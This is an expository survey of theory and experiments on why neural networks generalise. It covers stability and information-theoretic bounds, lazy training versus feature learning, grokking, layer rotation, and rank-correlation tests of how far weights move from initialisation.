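Most practical training uses momentum, which carries a fraction μ of each update into the next. Hardt and colleagues suspected that this speeds up training but harms generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, showed that the harm is limited for smooth convex losses. Their bounds match those for plain SGD up to a factor of order 1/(1−μ)^(3/2), which is about 32 for the common value μ = 0.9. Some weakening of the bounds is to be expected, because at μ = 0.9 each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as in a plain SGD step with the same learning rate.

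Lei and colleagues also dropped the limit L. For a smooth loss that is never negative, the squared length of the gradient is at most 2β times the loss, so steps get shorter as the training loss falls. The bound improves too, which brings the theory closer to how far the weights really move. With well-chosen learning rates, the excess over the best achievable test loss shrinks as 1/√m, the fastest rate possible in the worst case. The theorems still cover only convex losses.

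*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the learning rate in the non-convex case. A network is *homogeneous* of degree k if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Scaling all their weights by a positive number never changes which class they choose, so only the direction of the weight vector affects the classification. If the weights are rescaled to length one, a step with learning rate η on weights of length ‖w‖ is like a step with learning rate η‖w‖^(k−2) on the rescaled weights.

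For degree three, this effective rate is η‖w‖. Under the loss that Ma and colleagues use, gradient steps tend to shrink the weights, so the effective rate can fall as 1/t while the actual rate falls only as 1/√t. The resulting bound has the same form as the one from Hardt and colleagues. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, learning rates of order 1/√t trained faster and gave better accuracy than rates of order 1/t. The proof limits how far the weight vector turns, a quantity similar to layer rotation, which is measured separately for each layer.

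The theorem's condition excludes most of the networks in this debate. The labels must be noisy, and the training loss, measured on the sphere, must never fall below half of the best achievable loss on new data. A network that fits its training set perfectly, noise included, violates this condition. Ma and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary, since the generalisation gap of a network that fits the noise can't shrink to zero.

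Staying near the initial weights can also make a network stable by making its loss nearly convex. In the wide networks of the lazy-training theory, the output is almost linear in the weights within a fixed distance of the start. A convex loss of a linear function is convex, so the steps that two training runs share hardly push them apart. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, used this to prove uniform stability for deep networks with smooth non-linearities. The training method rescales each step according to how strongly the outputs respond to each direction in weight space, and moves the weights back whenever they leave a bounded region. The stability bound improves with width and with the smallest eigenvalue, during training, of the matrix of those responses. The limit on distance is part of the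 algorithm and takes the place of convexity in Hardt and colleagues' proof.

### When longer training helps

Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches do worse on test data than those trained with small ones. The large-batch networks also end closer to their initial weights. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the initial weights as large-batch ones.

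Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, traced the difference to the number of steps. With a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer steps. They tracked the weights' distance from initialisation during the early, high-learning-rate phase of training, mostly in 44-layer residual networks. This distance grew as the logarithm of the number of steps for every batch size.

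Hoffer and colleagues compared this to a particle wandering over a random landscape, which must cross higher and higher barriers to get further away. The time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so the particle's distance from its starting point grows very slowly. On flat ground, a random walk's distance would grow as the square root of the number of steps.

They then trained with large batches for as many steps as with small ones, and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. During training, they normalised the network's signals using means and standard deviations computed on small sub-batches instead of the whole batch. Together, these changes completely removed the disadvantage of large batches. They also found that continuing to train at a high learning rate after the validation error seemed to have stopped falling improved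 test accuracy, though the improvement appeared only once the learning rate was reduced. It seemed to correlate with how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and they suggested using that distance to decide when to lower the learning rate.

Hoffer and colleagues presented this as contrary to Hardt and colleagues' recommendation to train for as short a time as possible. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which give only an upper limit on the gap, but it shows how loosely the step budget follows the quantities it is meant to control. If the distance is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 at a constant learning rate multiplies the budget and the convex bound by ten, but the distance by only 1.25. The test error may fall over those same steps.

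The number of steps, and the distance that goes with it, cannot fully explain the batch-size effect. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) reports that with huge batches, or with the whole training set in each step (full-batch training), more training lowered the training loss but never reached the test accuracy of the small-batch baseline. At the same number of steps, full-batch training reached a lower training loss than batches of about 32,000 but still fell short on the test set.

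### How much the weights reveal about the data

Instead of swapping one example, one can measure how much the trained weights W reveal about the whole training set S. The *mutual information* I(W; S) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if the weights do not depend on the data. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

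$$|\text{expected gap}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2m}}$$

The formula resembles McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound because mutual information is the average KL divergence from the best possible prior, which is the distribution of final weights averaged over all training sets. With 50,000 examples, a mutual information of 1,000 nats means that the generalisation gap is at most 0.1.

For plain SGD, the mutual information can be infinite. A single weight that stores the exact average of some real-valued inputs reveals unlimited detail about them, although it may generalise perfectly well. Researchers therefore began with noisy gradient methods, which add random normal noise to every step. Noise with standard deviation σ per weight hides part of each move. A step of length at most ηL then reveals at most η²L²/(2σ²), the same expression as the divergence between two normal distributions whose centres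 are ηL apart. The final weights reveal no more than the whole path does, and the path reveals no more than the sum over its steps, so

$$|\text{expected gap}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{4m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{\sigma_t^2}}$$

With η = 0.1, L = 1 and σ = 0.1, each step reveals at most 0.5 nats, so after 5,000 steps with 50,000 examples the gap is at most 0.16. With σ = 0.01, the bound is a vacuous 1.6. The usual noisy method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds noise with variance proportional to the learning rate. The sum is then proportional to the step budget, and the bound grows as the square root of that budget. But noise strong enough to give a good bound can ruin the training. At σ = 0.1, the noise alone would reach a standard deviation of about 7 per weight over 5,000 steps if the gradients didn't counter it.

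*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to add noise to the algorithm itself. The proof instead analyses a copy of the network that takes the same steps as SGD, with random noise added to each. The mutual information between the copy's weights and the data is finite. The bound for the real network includes a penalty equal to how much more the accumulated noise raises the training loss than the loss on fresh examples. Flat minima keep this penalty small.

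One version of the bound depends only on where training ends. For noise of variance σ² in every direction, its main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_T-\mathbb{E}[W_T]\|^2}{4\sigma^2 m}}$$

The numerator is the mean squared distance between the final weights and their average over training sets and random orders. That average is the fixed point with the smallest mean squared distance to the final weights, so for given initial weights the numerator is at most the mean squared distance from initialisation. A short measured distance therefore limits this bound, which is a closer link than the one through the step budget. The numerator can also be small when the distance is long, if every run from the same start ends in nearly the same place.

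Later bounds of this kind also add up the variance of the steps along the path. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, tested one such bound, by Wang and Mao, on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. As they made the batches smaller, the actual generalisation gap fell but the bound rose, because smaller batches make the individual steps noisier and so increase the sum of their variances.

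Peng and colleagues let the virtual noise depend on everything in the run, including the data and the final weights, so it can be large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it is steep. The resulting bound followed the real gap as the batch size varied and was only a few percentage points above it. By this measure, a network generalises well if repeated runs end at weights that differ mainly along flat directions. But the calculation uses the curvature of the loss on new data, so it explains a gap more than it predicts one from the training set. Estimating the variation between end points also takes several training runs.

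Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, allowed the noise at each step to depend on the earlier steps, for example on the running averages of past gradients that Adam keeps. The noise then depends on the data, so the bound generally has an extra term for the difference between the actual noise and a reference the proof allows.

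### A proved limit on the information approach

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches in a setting where the right answer is known. It studies full-batch gradient descent on convex losses whose gradients have length at most L, with weights confined to a region of diameter R. After m² steps on m training examples with a learning rate of R/(L m^1.5), a stability bound limits the expected gap to 8LR/√m, which is 0.036 for L = R = 1 and 50,000 examples. Gradient descent also brings the training loss close enough to its minimum to reach the best possible rate.

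The cap on movement is also loose in this case. The step budget allows the weights to travel a path of length R√m, about 224 times the diameter of the region. The stability bound is still small because it divides the length of this path by the number of examples.

Haghifam and colleagues then constructed a learning problem in which the final weights contain so much information about the training set that mutual-information bounds fail to give this rate. Adding normal noise to the final weights does not help, because noise strong enough to hide the data raises the loss too much. McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound and a more recent variant also fail on this problem. Low information in the weights therefore does not explain why gradient descent generalises there.

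The result is about the worst case, so it does not rule out useful information bounds on ordinary images, and such bounds have been below 100% for noisy training of real networks. It does suggest why bounds based on equal noise in all directions are loose. Using more flexible noise, Peng and colleagues report a bound that shrinks as 1/√m for gradient descent on the same class of problems, where earlier information bounds do not shrink. This is possible because the trained weights may contain a lot of information about the data while lying close to other weights that contain little.

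### The shape of the whole trajectory

All these bounds apply to the weights at one moment, usually the end of training. Other work bounds the largest generalisation gap anywhere on a stretch of the training path, using a measure of how complicated that stretch is. Until recently, the bounds in that work also contained a mutual-information term that nobody could compute and that could be infinite.

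Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced that term with a form of stability. Let ρ measure how much the losses along the trajectory change when one training example changes, and let J be a number of examples that one can choose freely. Up to technical conditions,

$$\text{expected worst gap} \;\le\; 2\,R_J + 2J\rho$$

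where R_J is the Rademacher complexity of the visited weights on J fresh examples. If J is 1 and the trajectory is a single point, this gives the ordinary stability bound, up to a factor of two. If J is m and the set of weights is fixed in advance, ρ is zero and the capacity bound comes back. The choices in between combine the two arguments.

The complexity of the trajectory can then be measured by its shape. One such measure, the *lifetime sum*, is computed by joining nearby points into clusters at larger and larger scales and adding up the scales at which clusters merge. In its simplest form, the lifetime sum is the length of the shortest tree that connects all the visited weights. This tree can't be longer than the path, because the path itself connects them, and it is much shorter than the path when a run keeps returning to the same area.

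Tuci and colleagues tested the bound on an image transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and on a graph network trained on digits converted to graphs. They trained each model until it converged, then for 500 more steps on new data. To estimate ρ, they replaced 50 training examples, trained again, and compared losses on 500 held-out examples. The table shows the runs with batches of 64.

| Model | Learning rate | Estimated ρ | Worst gap | Bound |
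|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer | Higher | 0.00047 | 10.2 points | 104% |
| Image transformer | Lower | 0.00022 | 7.2 points | 68% |
| Graph network | Higher | 0.00026 | 5.5 points | 76% |
| Graph network | Lower | 0.00006 | 4.6 points | 48% |

For each model, the lower learning rate gave a smaller ρ and a smaller gap. The relationship between ρ and the gap was less consistent across models. The transformer at the lower learning rate had a smaller ρ but a larger gap than the graph network at the higher one. The bounds are about ten times the real gap. They are also somewhat optimistic, because 500 held-out examples are not enough to find the largest possible change in loss.

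These numbers do not test the shape of the trajectory, because Tuci and colleagues replaced R_J with an upper limit that depends only on the number of steps and on J. They did this to avoid estimating how steeply the loss changes with the weights. In a separate experiment to test the shape, they trained for 5,000 further steps over a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and training-set sizes, and compared the lifetime sum with the worst gap. The two rose together, and the lifetime sum rose more steeply with the gap when there were more examples, as the theory predicts. The correlation weakened for larger training sets, especially in the graph network. They suggest this was because training had not come close enough to a minimum in those runs.

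Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, extended these ideas to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse a gradual addition of noise. Most earlier theory for these models assumed that training had succeeded and ignored how it was done. In experiments with Adam on synthetic data, MNIST and butterfly pictures, the learning rate and batch size clearly changed the quality of the generated samples. The paper splits the model's error into several parts, including an ordinary generalisation gap, which it bounds using the length of the gradients or the shape of the training trajectory.

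## The view that good features require movement

The capacity, PAC-Bayes and stability arguments limit the generalisation gap, which is small even for a network that guesses at random. Suppose two networks learn to sort photographs into ten classes. The weights of network A move a distance of 1, and it gets 42% of the training images and 43% of the test images wrong. The weights of network B move a distance of 20, and it gets none of the training images and 9% of the test images wrong. A has a smaller gap than B, 1 point compared with 9, but B is much better at sorting new photographs.

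Some researchers think A does badly because its weights moved so little. Each hidden unit responds to some pattern in its input, and these responses are the network's *features*. The patterns are random before training. If the hidden weights barely change, the network has to build its answers from these random patterns. A unit can come to detect fur or wheels only if its weights move.

The argument is stronger when every network fits its training set perfectly, because the generalisation gap then equals the test error. If the networks whose weights moved less do worse on new data, they also have larger gaps, so the distance moved ranks the networks wrongly on both measures.

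### Making a network lazy on purpose

Chizat and colleagues tested how much accuracy a network loses in lazy training, where its weights barely move. They multiplied the output of VGG-11, a convolutional image network, by a constant α and trained it on CIFAR-10. As they raised α from 1 to 10,000,000, test accuracy dropped and then levelled off.

They also trained widened versions of VGG-11 and of a residual network, with α at 1 and at 10,000,000. With α at 10,000,000, every ReLU unit was active for the same inputs before and after training, which indicates that the networks had become linear in their weights.

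| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% | −1.7 points |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% | −0.7 points |
| Residual network, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% | 8.4 points |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% | 10.2 points |

The lazy networks are real cases of network A, but part of their poor performance comes from slow training. They had far more weights than training images and should have been able to fit them all, but the matrix K had such small eigenvalues that gradient descent would have needed far longer to do so. Other methods with fixed features did much better than these two networks, at 82% to 84%, and a linearised network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4%. So the table overstates how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features, although none of these methods matched the ordinary networks.

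Chizat and colleagues saw the same effect on an artificial task. They trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU units to imitate one with three, using 1,000 examples with 100 input numbers each. The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it reached that of the linearised model. The lazy networks still had a high test loss when training was stopped at the best moment. The researchers also varied the network's width, H. With a factor of 1/√H in front of the sum over the hidden units, the test loss rose with H, but with a factor of 1/H it stayed close to zero.

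These experiments also show that a short distance is not evidence of low capacity when the output scale α can vary. Multiplying α by ten makes the weights move a tenth as far, but each unit of distance then changes the output ten times as much. The smaller ball that the weights stay in therefore contains functions that are just as varied.

### How the scaling of a wide network decides whether it learns features

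Chizat and colleagues' two prefactors are special cases of a more general rule. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied every *parametrisation* that sets each layer's multiplier, the size of its initial weights, and the learning rate as powers of the width. At a finite width, the choice of parametrisation only changes some constants, but as the width grows, it determines whether the hidden units change at all during training.

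One training step on a network with one hidden layer shows why. The step changes the input to each hidden unit by an amount proportional to the unit's outgoing weight times any multiplier on the hidden layer's updates. The table compares two parametrisations at a width of 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Parametrisation | Outgoing weight of a unit | Multiplier on the update | Change in the unit's input | Change in the network's output |
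|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximal update | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows, the changes in 10,000 units add up to a change of about 1 in the output, so both networks learn. In the kernel row, each unit changes only slightly, and its change vanishes as the width goes to infinity. In the maximal update row, a unit that started with an input of about 1 has changed completely.

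Yang and Hu proved that if training an infinitely wide network changes its function without blowing up, the network either changes its last hidden layer's features or follows a linear model with a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. The default parametrisation in common software falls on the kernel side, because its learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu stress that ordinary networks of finite width do learn features under this parametrisation.

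The strongest argument for feature learning concerns *pretraining*, in which a network trains on one large task and then adapts to others. In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves the features unchanged, so it does not help a new output layer trained on top of them. Yang and Hu showed that it also does not help when the whole network is trained further on the new task. They compared the two limits on Word2Vec, which learns a vector for every word so that related words lie close together. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated the two groups. The feature-learning limit also did better than finite-width networks, both on Word2Vec and at recognising handwritten characters from a few examples each.

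*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) extends the idea to depth. It defines *complete feature learning* as training in which no layer is lazy with respect to any subset of the weights before it. The paper compares three depth scalings, and only the one that meets this condition had a validation loss that fell steadily as the network got deeper.

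Learning features may take less movement than one would expect, as the 512 × 512 layer showed, and a wider layer needs to move even less relative to its size. In a 10,000 × 10,000 layer with the same kind of initialisation, changing the weight matrix by 1% of its Frobenius norm is enough to change all 10,000 outputs for one input by about their usual size. So it is safe to say that features require some movement in the right direction, but a small relative distance doesn't show that a network has kept its random features.

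### Large initial weights and memorisation

A lazy network can also fit its training set perfectly and fail to generalise. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, varying only the standard deviation σ of the hidden layer's initial weights. With a sine non-linearity, test accuracy fell towards chance as σ rose, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The gradients became tiny relative to the weights, so the weights stayed close to their initial values.

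The failure can be explained by how little the hidden features of different images overlap. With the sine activation, the average overlap between the features of two images x and x′ is at most exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) per unit. For images a distance of 1 apart, this bound is 0.61 when σ is 1 and 0.000004 when σ is 5. When σ is large, a training step that corrects the answer on one cat image therefore does almost nothing for the next.

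The distance theory can account for this failure. If no two images share any features, K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula rᵀK⁻¹r gives the same distance for true labels as for random ones. A bound built on that formula would be vacuous, which is consistent with the failure. The experiment rules out the cruder idea that a network generalises well because its weights changed little compared with their initial size.

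ReLU networks also got worse as σ grew, but the drop was smaller and levelled off. This drop is surprising because scaling the weights of a ReLU layer only scales its output. Mehta and colleagues traced it to the loss. With cross-entropy and very small initial outputs, the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Every cat image then produces the same error signal, which raises the score for "cat" and lowers the other nine equally. With very large initial outputs, the network gives nearly all the probability to a random class for each image, so two cat images produce different error signals and pull the weights in different directions. Dividing the outputs by a suitable constant before computing the loss should remove this effect.

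To measure the effect, they averaged the inner product of the gradients over pairs of examples in the same class and divided it by the squared average gradient length. This alignment fell along with test accuracy as σ, the scale of the initial weights, rose. The corresponding measure for hidden features was higher in convolutional networks than in plain ones and lower when the labels were shuffled. Reducing the initial weights below a certain size no longer seemed to help.

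### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then starts to do well. Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in networks learning arithmetic with remainders. Grokking is useful here because a single training run produces a solution that generalises badly and, later, one that generalises well.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking run moves from lazy training to feature learning, which they call "rich" training. The weights first move within the directions given by the initial gradients, towards the fit that the linearised model would find. This fit is poor if the initial features suit the task badly. Later the weights leave those directions and the features adapt.

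"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" analyses the target y = ½(β·x)², where x has D entries and β is a direction the network has to learn. The network has one hidden layer with non-linearity φ(h) = h + εh²/2, and ε sets how well its initial kernel handles quadratic functions. Kernel regression with that kernel needs about D²/(2ε) examples, while a network that learns β needs a number of order D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 50,000 examples compared with a few hundred. With a few thousand examples, kernel regression fails on new data but a network that learns β can succeed. A network that starts lazy, behaving like kernel regression, and learns features slowly will therefore grok, fitting the training data long before it generalises.

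As in the work of Chizat and colleagues, a factor α on the output controls laziness. Raising α lengthened the delay before the network generalised, and lowering it removed grokking. The same adjustment worked on a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, learning modular addition. Earlier explanations had relied on weight decay shrinking the weights late in training. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking using plain gradient descent without weight decay, in runs where the length of the weight vector increased. These networks generalised well after they had moved beyond the solution near their starting weights.

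Work since 2025 has refined this account:

- *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal analysis of the two phases. Training converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly, among weights that fit the training data, towards the feature-learning one.
- *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that there is no abrupt switch. The hidden features improve slowly throughout training, but the output layer stays biased towards the training examples until the features are good enough.
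- *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) studies runs with weight decay, where the features go on developing after the fit over a time of order 1/(learning rate × weight decay). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.001, that is on the order of 10,000 steps. If the decay is too strong, the features fail to grow or the network stops fitting its data.

Grokking does not prove that features have changed, however. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, constructed fixed-feature models in which the delay can be arbitrarily long and the final jump in accuracy arbitrarily sudden. The delay comes from differences in learning speed. For example, one pattern might have an eigenvalue of 1 and account for 99% of the initial training loss, while another has an eigenvalue of 0.001 and accounts for the other 1% but most of the error on new data. Gradient descent learns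 the first a thousand times faster, so the training loss falls sharply long before the test error does.

Even in this example, the weights have to move for the network to generalise. By the distance formula, they move about three times as far to fit the slow pattern as to fit the fast one. Amir's result shows that a late improvement doesn't imply that the network has learned new features. Kumar and colleagues have better evidence than the delay alone, because they measured the features aligning with the task and could control the delay through α.

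Fixed features don't always lead to grokking either. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026), enlarging a structured set of fixed features lowered test accuracy from 100% to near chance, with no late recovery.

### Which layers have to move

All these experiments treat the network as a whole, but Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer controlled how far each layer's weight vector rotated. Their method, Layca, takes SGD's step for a layer, removes the part that would only change the length of the weight vector, and rescales the rest in proportion to that length. After the step, it restores the vector to its original length. The learning rate therefore sets the angle the vector rotates at each step.

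"Layer rotation: a surprisingly powerful indicator of generalization in deep networks?" measures how far each layer rotates during training by the cosine distance between its current and initial weights. The experiments varied the rate of rotation and let early or late layers rotate faster. On all five image tasks, test accuracy was best when nearly every layer reached a rotation of 1, which means its weights were at a right angle to their initial values. Two random vectors with many entries are also almost at a right angle, so by this measure no trace of the initial weights remains. A very slight rotation was already enough for 100% training accuracy.

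Plain SGD rotated the layers unevenly and by less than 1, and its test accuracy was lower than Layca's. Adding weight decay brought the rotations to 1 and raised the accuracy to Layca's level. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also looked directly at the features of a small network trained on MNIST digits. More rotation produced the same features, more fully developed and with less of the random initial pattern visible.

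The exceptions came at very high learning rates, where SGD rotated some layers abruptly in the first steps without reducing the loss, and test accuracy suffered. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer had no theory to explain their finding. Rotation is hard to separate from its causes, because raising the rotation rate means raising the learning rate, which also changes the noise in SGD and the kind of minimum it finds.

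In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested how much a trained network depends on the movement of each layer. They reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and measured the test error without retraining. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer ruined the predictions, but resetting any other made little difference. Replacing any layer with *new* random weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the network depended on the later layers' particular initial weights even though those layers hardly needed training.

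Zhang and colleagues called the layers that tolerate a reset *ambient* and the others *critical*. Upper layers were more robust in wider networks and less robust on harder tasks. In residual networks, the critical layers were spread through the depth. The table gives test errors for residual networks, with resets applied to whole blocks of layers. The last two columns are for networks trained with most blocks either frozen at their initial weights or missing.

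| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Most blocks never trained | Same blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

Resetting one layer at a time makes the layers look more dispensable than they are. Resetting all the ambient layers together seriously damaged the network, although about half the layers, carefully chosen, could be reset at once. On ImageNet, leaving most blocks untrained lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Movement in many layers is therefore useful even where no single layer needs it, which makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer.

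Whether a layer tolerated a reset was only loosely related to how far its weights had moved. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation in the MNIST network, a visible one in a VGG network and a weak one in a residual network. The relation became unclear again when they added weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals during training.

More movement in the last layers can go with worse generalisation. Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 passes through the data, varying the width and the share of shuffled labels. The further the final layers had moved, the larger the gap between training and test loss. For the early layers, the relation differed between networks too small to fit the data and networks with capacity to spare. Resetting the last few layers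 after training often lowered the test loss, perhaps because it removed memorised noise.

This suggests that early layers move to learn features and late layers move to memorise what the features can't explain. The evidence is narrow. Shuffling labels makes a network memorise and also moves its weights further, so we would expect the two to be correlated across noise levels. Wang and Yang tested only fully connected networks and left other architectures as an open question. But the networks that did best when every layer had turned fully from its initial direction were convolutional and trained on true labels.

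### When learning features does worse

Networks that learn features don't always generalise better than lazy ones, even without label noise. In earlier experiments, fully connected networks had classified images better when they were lazy. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and offered an explanation.

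When a network with one hidden ReLU layer learns features, its units gather around a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. The output is then a sum of relatively few ramps with sharp corners. A lazy network keeps its units spread over all directions and produces a smoother function. If the target function changes only gradually across the input space, the smoother function is closer to it.

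Petrini and colleagues calculated how fast the error falls with the number of examples n, for random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. The error shrinks as n^(−β). For a very smooth target, the exponents are

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{2(d-1)+2}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{(d-1)+3}{d-1}$$

when the lazy network uses the neural tangent kernel. They are equal for d = 2. For d = 5 they are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 in the lazy network and 56 in the other. For a rough target the exponents are the same. The derivation is partly heuristic, but numerical experiments agreed with it.

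For images, they looked at small smooth distortions that shift each pixel by about one position and leave the content recognisable. A good classifier should hardly react to them. They compared each network's reaction to such a distortion with its reaction to random noise of the same size. By this measure, the lazy networks were less sensitive to the distortions on all three datasets.

Feature learning instead generalises better when the target depends on only a few directions in the input, because units that align with those directions are insensitive to the rest. It also does better in modern convolutional networks trained on the same images. Petrini and colleagues note that the best architectures often lack tolerance to distortions before training and acquire it by learning features, so tolerance built in by convolution may not explain the result. They regard the success of feature learning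 in these networks as still unexplained.

Later work treats the amount of feature learning as something to tune. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares a single step of feature learning with the best model that takes no such step, and derives conditions under which the step does and does not lower the error. According to *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026), an intermediate strength of feature learning tends to generalise best in practice, although theoretical studies often conclude that stronger is better.

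## Does distance predict the gap when one setting changes?

If staying near the initial weights keeps the gap small, then among networks that fit their training data equally well, those whose weights moved less should usually have smaller gaps. The opposite should often hold if good features require movement. Researchers have tested this by training thousands of networks with different settings and comparing how far each one moved with how well it did on new data.

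### Why a plain correlation misleads

*Dropout* switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. It usually shrinks the generalisation gap. It also makes the training data harder to fit, so the weights take more steps and travel further before the loss reaches a given level. Distance and gap will therefore move in opposite directions when the amount of dropout varies, even if distance has no effect on the gap. Varying other settings can make distance and gap rise and fall together, also without distance affecting the gap.

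Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warned in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) against drawing conclusions from experiments that change only one or two settings, such as width or batch size, because the setting may cause the changes in both the measure and the gap. They also warned against experiments that shuffle different shares of the labels, because such data do not represent ordinary training. Much of the early evidence that distance predicts the gap, including Nagarajan and Kolter's, came from these two kinds of experiment.

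To compare many networks at once, they used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the larger distance also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means that distance ranks the networks in the same order as the gap does, −1 means that it ranks them in the reverse order, and an unrelated quantity would have a τ of 0 on average. If there are no ties, distance orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly.

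Four made-up networks show how τ can mislead:

| Network | Distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, no dropout | 10 | 20 points |
| Shallow, with dropout | 12 | 16 points |
| Deep, no dropout | 5 | 12 points |
| Deep, with dropout | 7 | 8 points |

Distance and the gap put four of the six pairs in the same order, so τ is 0.33. The positive score comes entirely from the pairs that differ in depth. Anyone using distance to decide whether to add dropout would choose wrongly for both the shallow and the deep network.

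Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting. For each setting, they averaged τ over the groups, and then they averaged the results over the settings. In the example, τ is −1 for dropout and +1 for depth, so the average is 0. They illustrated the difference with a quantity that ranks networks perfectly by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their experiment, it would have a plain τ of 0.36 but an average of 0.11.

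### The 2019 experiment

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying seven settings with three values each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01. If they had used a fixed number of passes through the data instead, some networks would have fitted their training data better than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. They discarded the networks that never reached 0.01, fewer than 5% of the total. They didn't use data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), because with it many networks could not reach that loss.

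The table gives the scores for distance from initialisation. The last column converts each score into the share of pairs in which the network that moved further also had the larger gap.

| Setting changed | Values | Score | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 | −0.32 | 34% |
| Dropout | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | −0.83 | 8% |
| Learning rate | three per optimiser | −0.72 | 14% |
| Depth | 2, 4, 8 blocks | +0.53 | 76% |
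| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp | −0.21 | 39% |
| Weight decay | none and two strengths | −0.67 | 17% |
| Width | 192, 384, 768 channels | −0.17 | 42% |
| Average of the seven | | −0.34 | 33% |
| All networks together (plain τ) | | −0.26 | 37% |

A negative score means that the networks that moved further usually had smaller gaps. Almost all the networks had more than 99% training accuracy, so a smaller gap also meant lower test error. For six of the seven settings, choosing the network that had stayed closer to its start would have been worse than choosing at random.

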